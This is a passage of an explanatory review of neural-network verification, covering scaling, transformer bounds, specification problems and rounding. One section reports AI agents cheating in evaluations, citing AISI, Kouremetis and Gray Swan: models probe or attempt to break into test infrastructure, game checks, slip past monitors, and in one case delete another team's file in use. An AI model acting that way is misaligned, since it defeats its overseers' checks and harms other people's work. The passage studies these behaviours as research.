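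VeriVITAL's own approach to larger networks does not provide certainty. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a sample of results to predict a range for future ones. Ladner and colleagues trace the approach to a 2025 paper by Navid Hashemi, Johnson and others at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, about networks that label regions of an image.

In its simplest form, the method runs the network on randomly chosen inputs and measures how far each output is from a reference value. If the limit is set at the largest distance among 999 samples, and the next input comes from the same random source, the chance that its output exceeds the limit is at most 1 in 1,000. The computing time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, so the method avoids a rapid growth in the number of cases to check as networks get larger.

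But the guarantee is much weaker than local robustness because it is about random inputs, and an attacker would look for the worst one. If counterexamples make up one billionth of the allowed inputs, 999 samples will almost certainly miss them. Ladner and colleagues don't say which of NNV's competition answers came from this method, so some of the properties NNV "verified" on the larger networks may have only probabilistic support.

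Using more GPUs keeps the guarantee, but so far the gains are modest. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of sharing the work between two GPUs. In their test, splitting the calculation almost halved the peak memory on each GPU, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but their version has to use crude interval bounds inside the parts it splits. On a shallow digit classifier, the results matched those from a single GPU almost exactly. On a deeper one, the bounds remained sound but were off by up to about 790, which would make most proofs impossible.

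The other method distributed only the storage of the weights across GPUs and reassembled each layer when the calculation needed it. The bounds were identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks. The method saved no memory once the verifier began splitting neurons, because the slopes then took up nearly all of it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to distribute the slopes as well.

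Neither technique deals with the special difficulty of attention, which multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improved the bounds on these products. If $q$ and $k$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $qk \le q$ and $qk \le k$. An earlier method always used the first of these bounds, which is poor when $q$ is large and $k$ is small. The new method can use any blend

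$$qk \le (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha k, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and searches for the $\alpha$ that works best for each product.

They tested this on transformers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. All of these networks classify reviews as positive or negative. The specification allows small changes to the list of numbers that represents one word, while the other words stay fixed. For the six-layer models, the new method could prove robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. This is real progress on verifying networks that process text, but their output is still a single label. The team behind NeuralSAT, another competition entrant, is also working towards verifying larger language models with a method called ZonoGPT, which Ladner and colleagues cite.

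A model that writes text is harder to verify, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a finite number of states and numerical weights on the moves between them. Computer scientists already have good methods for analysing such machines. The proposal covers single-layer transformers, and in general the automaton only approximates them.

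Building the automaton requires filling in a table of the model's outputs, with a row for every text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), texts of up to three tokens would need more than $10^{14}$ rows. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the method on real transformers because the table grows exponentially with text length.

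*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks real language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Its tool, LLMChecker, analyzes what a model may write after one particular starting text, rather than the model's weights. At each step it keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 90%, or until it has kept a maximum number of tokens. It then calculates the exact probability that text from this tree of continuations has a measurable property, such as gender bias.

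This makes the size of the model much less important, but the result covers only one prompt, a limited length and the continuations in the tree. If the tool keeps 90% of the probability at each step, after ten tokens the tree covers only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the total probability. Even if the tool found no biased text in the tree, the other 65% would be unchecked. This is a serious gap for safety, since the worst outputs may well be rare.

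### Could AI remove the limit?

Vibecheck is the best evidence so far of what AI can do for verification. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. nnenum, another tool by Wehbe, Bak and a colleague, came eleventh. NNV, which dates to at least 2020, solved 1,991 problems.

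So AI can now greatly reduce the work of building a strong verifier, at least for people who know the field. Bak is a verification expert who helps organise the competition, and the project could draw on public benchmarks and years of published research. Vibecheck combines several known techniques, including star sets and α,β-CROWN's adjustable slopes, with a GPU-based case-splitting method that its builders call "maybe new".

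It is less clear that AI has greatly reduced the computation that verification itself needs. Vibecheck nearly matched the best existing tool, α,β-CROWN, but the gap was wider on some of the hardest problems. It solved 55.0% of the challenging certified training set, compared with 63.3% for α,β-CROWN, and it also did worse on the vision transformers. Better code also can't remove the exponential worst case unless there is a fast method for 3-SAT, which most computer scientists doubt.

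Verification can still get much faster on the problems people care about, even if the worst case stays bad. When researchers first tried the ACAS Xu problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 of them within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many. AI might well bring further speed-ups, or help people train networks that are easier to verify. But each ACAS Xu network has just 300 neurons, so frontier models would still be far too large to verify even after a similar speed-up.

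## What a proved property says about a system's safety

Even if verifiers could handle a network of any size, someone would still have to state exactly what to prove. This is hard when language is involved, even for tiny networks like the roughly 4,000-parameter ones in safeNLP, a VNN-COMP benchmark about chatbots.

### A filter for chatbots

EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. Marco Casadio and three colleagues designed safeNLP partly around this rule, and Ladner and colleagues reproduce their description of safeNLP. One of safeNLP's two networks detects whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human, and the other detects whether a user is asking a medical question.

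A verifier needs a set of numerical inputs, so the designers had to turn "ways of asking this question" into numbers. They took a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and made variants with the same meaning, by changing letters or words or by having a language model rephrase it. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, converted each variant into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence. In safeNLP the list has 30 numbers. The designers then drew the smallest box around the variants. If $e_k(s_i)$ is the $k$-th number for variant $s_i$, the box contains every point $z$ with

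$$\min_i e_k(s_i) \;\le\; z_k \;\le\; \max_i e_k(s_i) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, 30.$$

The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the network answers "yes" everywhere in the box. The benchmark contains 1,080 of these problems.

The proof covers every point in the box, but users type sentences, and Sentence-BERT, which decides where each sentence lands, is outside the proof. A new paraphrase is covered only if all 30 of its numbers fall within the box. Suppose, for illustration, that the designers drew 20 paraphrases at random and that the 30 numbers varied independently. The next paraphrase would fall within the range of any one number with probability 19/21, and within all 30 ranges with probability

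$$(19/21)^{30} \approx 5\%.$$

With 100 paraphrases the figure would be about 55%. Real embeddings don't vary independently, so these figures aren't estimates for safeNLP, but they show how easily a box in 30 dimensions can miss paraphrases. A sentence with a different meaning could also fall inside the box, and then the proof would guarantee the wrong answer.

The proof also covers only the label, so the chatbot could still lie in its reply. A developer could fix this by sending every flagged message to a standard human-written reply. The designers suggest a similar use for verified networks, as filters for larger systems. This is sensible, but it still depends on the step from words to embedding, which the proof doesn't cover. If size were no obstacle, a verifier could include Sentence-BERT in the proof, but someone would then have to define the set of all sentences that ask whether a chatbot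 is human, and nobody has such a definition.

### Trying to specify "does not cheat"

AI agents, which work through a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or command line, sometimes cheat. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes this as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. To prove that a model $f$ never does so, one would need to write down how it interacts with its environment $E$. At step $t$ the model reads the task $q$ and everything that has happened so far, then takes an action $a_t$. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, such as the contents of a file:

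$$a_t = f(q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}), \qquad o_t = E(a_1, \dots, a_t).$$

The specification would require that, for every task and environment in some set, the whole sequence of actions and observations stays out of a set called $\text{Cheat}$.

Even the set of environments is hard to specify. If it allows any text as an observation, it includes web pages that falsely tell the agent a shortcut is permitted, and the proof will probably fail. A smaller set leaves out things that can happen. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports giving a model a hacking exercise that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test infrastructure. A specification that modelled only the intended target machine would not have covered this.

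Defining $\text{Cheat}$ is harder still. An agent cheats when it passes a task's check without meeting the task's intent, so the verifier needs a formula for the intent. But a developer who had that formula could often use it as the check, and the agent could then pass only by meeting the intent. The main exception is an intent that is easy to state but impractical to test fully. For example, a program may be required to sort every list correctly, but tests can try only a few lists, so an agent could write a program that hard-codes the answers to those. A proof would help here, but it would be about the program, not the agent's weights.

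One could instead write narrower rules, such as "never open the file that contains the answers". An operating system can enforce that rule by denying access, again without any proof about the network. But a list of rules covers only what its writers thought of. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 33.0% of runs when the prompt didn't mention cheating. A prompt that listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure cut this to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure. Unlike a prompt, a proof would guarantee that the model never did anything on the list, but it wouldn't rule out behaviours the list left out.

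Another option is to define the property using a second network, as VNN-COMP's cGAN benchmark does. One network generates road images with a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the request. A proof shows that the estimate meets this requirement, even if it is wrong about the image. For a property about cheating, the second network would be something like the language model that AISI uses to monitor its tests. AISI accepts that this monitor may miss some cases, so a model could provably pass the monitor's check and still cheat.

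### How people judge cheating now

For now, people find out whether models cheat by testing them. AISI runs a monitor over the full record of a model's reasoning and actions, and staff also review transcripts by hand. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least sometimes. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Efroni considers both human and AI judges unreliable, and instead plants detectable shortcuts in tasks so that software can record when an agent takes one.

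Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

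Faisal also describes one of the failures, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using. The rule "do not delete a marked file" is easy to write if the system marks files in use. But if the only evidence that a file is in use is a message between colleagues, the rule needs a formal account of what the message means, even though a person reading the record can see the problem without one.

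These results are useful to anyone choosing a model, and no current verifier could provide them. But they are much weaker than a proof. Even if a model didn't cheat in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of cheating on similar tasks could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

### A car with known equations

Neural networks that control machines offer the best case for proofs about real-world safety. ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, includes a category for such controllers. Johnson co-authored the category's latest report, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). NNV took part in earlier years but was not one of the four tools in 2026.

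One of the 12 benchmarks is an adaptive cruise control system, which has to keep a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. For each car, the position $x$, speed $v$ and acceleration $a$ follow

$$\dot{x} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = a, \qquad \dot{a} = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2.$$

The dots mean rates of change, and the last term is air drag. The command $a_c$ tells the car how hard to accelerate or brake. For the following car, a network with five layers of 20 neurons chooses a new command every 0.1 seconds, based on the speeds and the distance between the cars. The car ahead brakes with $a_c = -2$. For the next five seconds, the distance between the cars must satisfy

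$$D \ge 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}},$$

where $v_{\text{ego}}$ is the speed of the following car.

The verifier starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and computes every command the network could give. It then uses the equations to find every state the cars could reach in the next 0.1 seconds, and feeds the result back into the network. Fifty rounds cover the five seconds. Over-approximation can build up from round to round, but all four tools proved the property, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

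This example has all three components of guaranteed safe AI, and the proof covers what happens on the road as well as the network's output. But the specification is not very demanding. The cars start at least 79 metres apart, and the rule requires only about 52. By the same equations, a following car that held its speed would be about 67 metres behind after five seconds and would break the rule less than two seconds later. The proof also covers only one braking manoeuvre by the car ahead.

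Engineers can write this world model because the network acts on the world through a single number, and the car's response to that number is well understood. A frontier model produces text or computer commands, whose effects depend on who reads them or which systems carry them out. There are no comparable equations for those effects, and a faster verifier wouldn't supply them.

The collision-avoidance benchmark in the same competition shows that a safety verdict can depend on an assumption about human behavior, even when the person has few options. Its networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot has at most three accelerations to choose from at a time. In one case, the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second. Two tools proved this case safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a near collision if the pilot always makes the worst choice.

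Technical assumptions can matter just as much. On a pendulum-balancing benchmark, three tools proved that the controller works when it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption it found a violation for the same network and pendulum.

The controllers are also small, with at most a thousand neurons. Even so, no tool could verify a spacecraft docking benchmark. The equations for the spacecraft are fairly simple, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the benchmark's nonlinear safety condition.

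### Languages for specifications

Sasaki and colleagues still distribute their specifications as plain text and would like a standard format. VNN-COMP has had one, VNN-LIB, since its second year, but the original version could express very little. Ladner and colleagues cite *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), by Johnson and ten co-authors, for this limitation. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no proper definition of its syntax, so different tools could read the same file slightly differently. It also could not describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network.

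An example is the requirement that a larger input should produce a larger output:

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x').$$

A network that estimates how many records match a database query shouldn't give a smaller estimate for a broader query. This condition involves two runs of the network $f$, and the old format allowed only one.

Benchmark designers got around such limits by changing the network. In a power-grid benchmark, for example, they added layers that calculate how far a proposed solution would violate the physical constraints, because VNN-LIB could not express the trigonometric functions involved. Anyone who wants to know what the proof means must also check these added layers.

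VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict types, and supports nonlinear operations and multiple networks. All the benchmarks in the competition's main track provided specifications in this format. The new format makes it easier to ask whether a compressed network agrees with the original, or whether a controller meets a nonlinear safety condition. But it doesn't help much with cheating, because people lack a precise definition of cheating to formalize.

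### Does the proof hold for the network that runs?

Most verifiers reason as though a network used exact arithmetic. Computers round, and the result can depend on the order in which they add. The common 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217, so a computer that uses it calculates

$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216 = 0,$$

but gets 1 if it does the subtraction first. A network that compares this result with 0.5 could therefore give different answers on two machines. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, cite several papers showing that rounding can fool verifiers. One of these, *No Soundness in the Real World* by Szász and co-authors (2025), concerns the order of operations on the machine that runs the network.

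Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid the problem for small networks whose weights a language model wrote directly from a description. Many of these weights are small whole numbers. If the absolute values of the terms in each sum total at most $2^{24}$, in suitable units, the computer never rounds, so the order of addition makes no difference. They certified 12 of 15 networks in this or a similar way, one after correcting a single number. For one network, which checks card numbers, the proof covers all $10^{16}$ possible inputs. Where weights such as 0.01 make rounding unavoidable, they calculate the largest possible error and prove that the output clears its threshold by more than that error.

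The guarantee still depends on the hardware settings and can fail in 16-bit arithmetic, which developers often use to run large models faster. One network that finds distances in mazes gives wrong answers in 16-bit arithmetic after 684 steps. Trained networks rarely have such simple weights, so a verifier would usually need the error calculation for them, and the possible error tends to grow with the size of the network.

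Rounding also affects counterexamples. VNN-COMP used to accept a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the specification. Suppose the specification is $y \le 1$ and the largest possible output is 0.99995. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could prove the property while another reported a counterexample, and the organisers could have counted both as correct. In 2026, the input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers ran the network themselves to check the output. A counterexample whose output came within 0.0001 of a violation still earned points, but it no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof.

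Under the new rules, the organisers recorded these incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the main track:

| Tool | Count |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

No incorrect results were recorded for the other five tools, including NNV and n2v. The counts don't separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, and false proofs are much worse for safety. Agate's developer blames its total on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so Agate probably didn't "prove" hundreds of false properties.

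A low count of incorrect results isn't strong evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values and reports a property as proved if none of the values it finds violates that property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers nevertheless credited it with 204 proved properties. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A few benchmarks address this with planted counterexamples or known answers.

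A better solution is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Take the earlier two-input network, where $y_1 + y_2 = 2\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_1 \le 1$, and the specification $y_1 + y_2 \le 3$. A counterexample would need $2\alpha_1 > 3$, but doubling $\alpha_1 \le 1$ gives $2\alpha_1 \le 2$. The verifier only has to supply "double this inequality", and the checker can confirm the contradiction with exact fractions. When a verifier splits neurons into cases, it must supply such a calculation for every case, so the proof of a hard property can become very large.

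Research on verifiers that produce proofs goes back at least to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), by Isac and co-authors, and the NeuralSAT team has published its own method. Ladner and colleagues say the competition's long-term goal is to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. That would catch bugs in the verifier, and SobolBox's 204 answers would no longer count. To cover the deployed network as well, the proof would have to account for rounding on the machine that runs the network.
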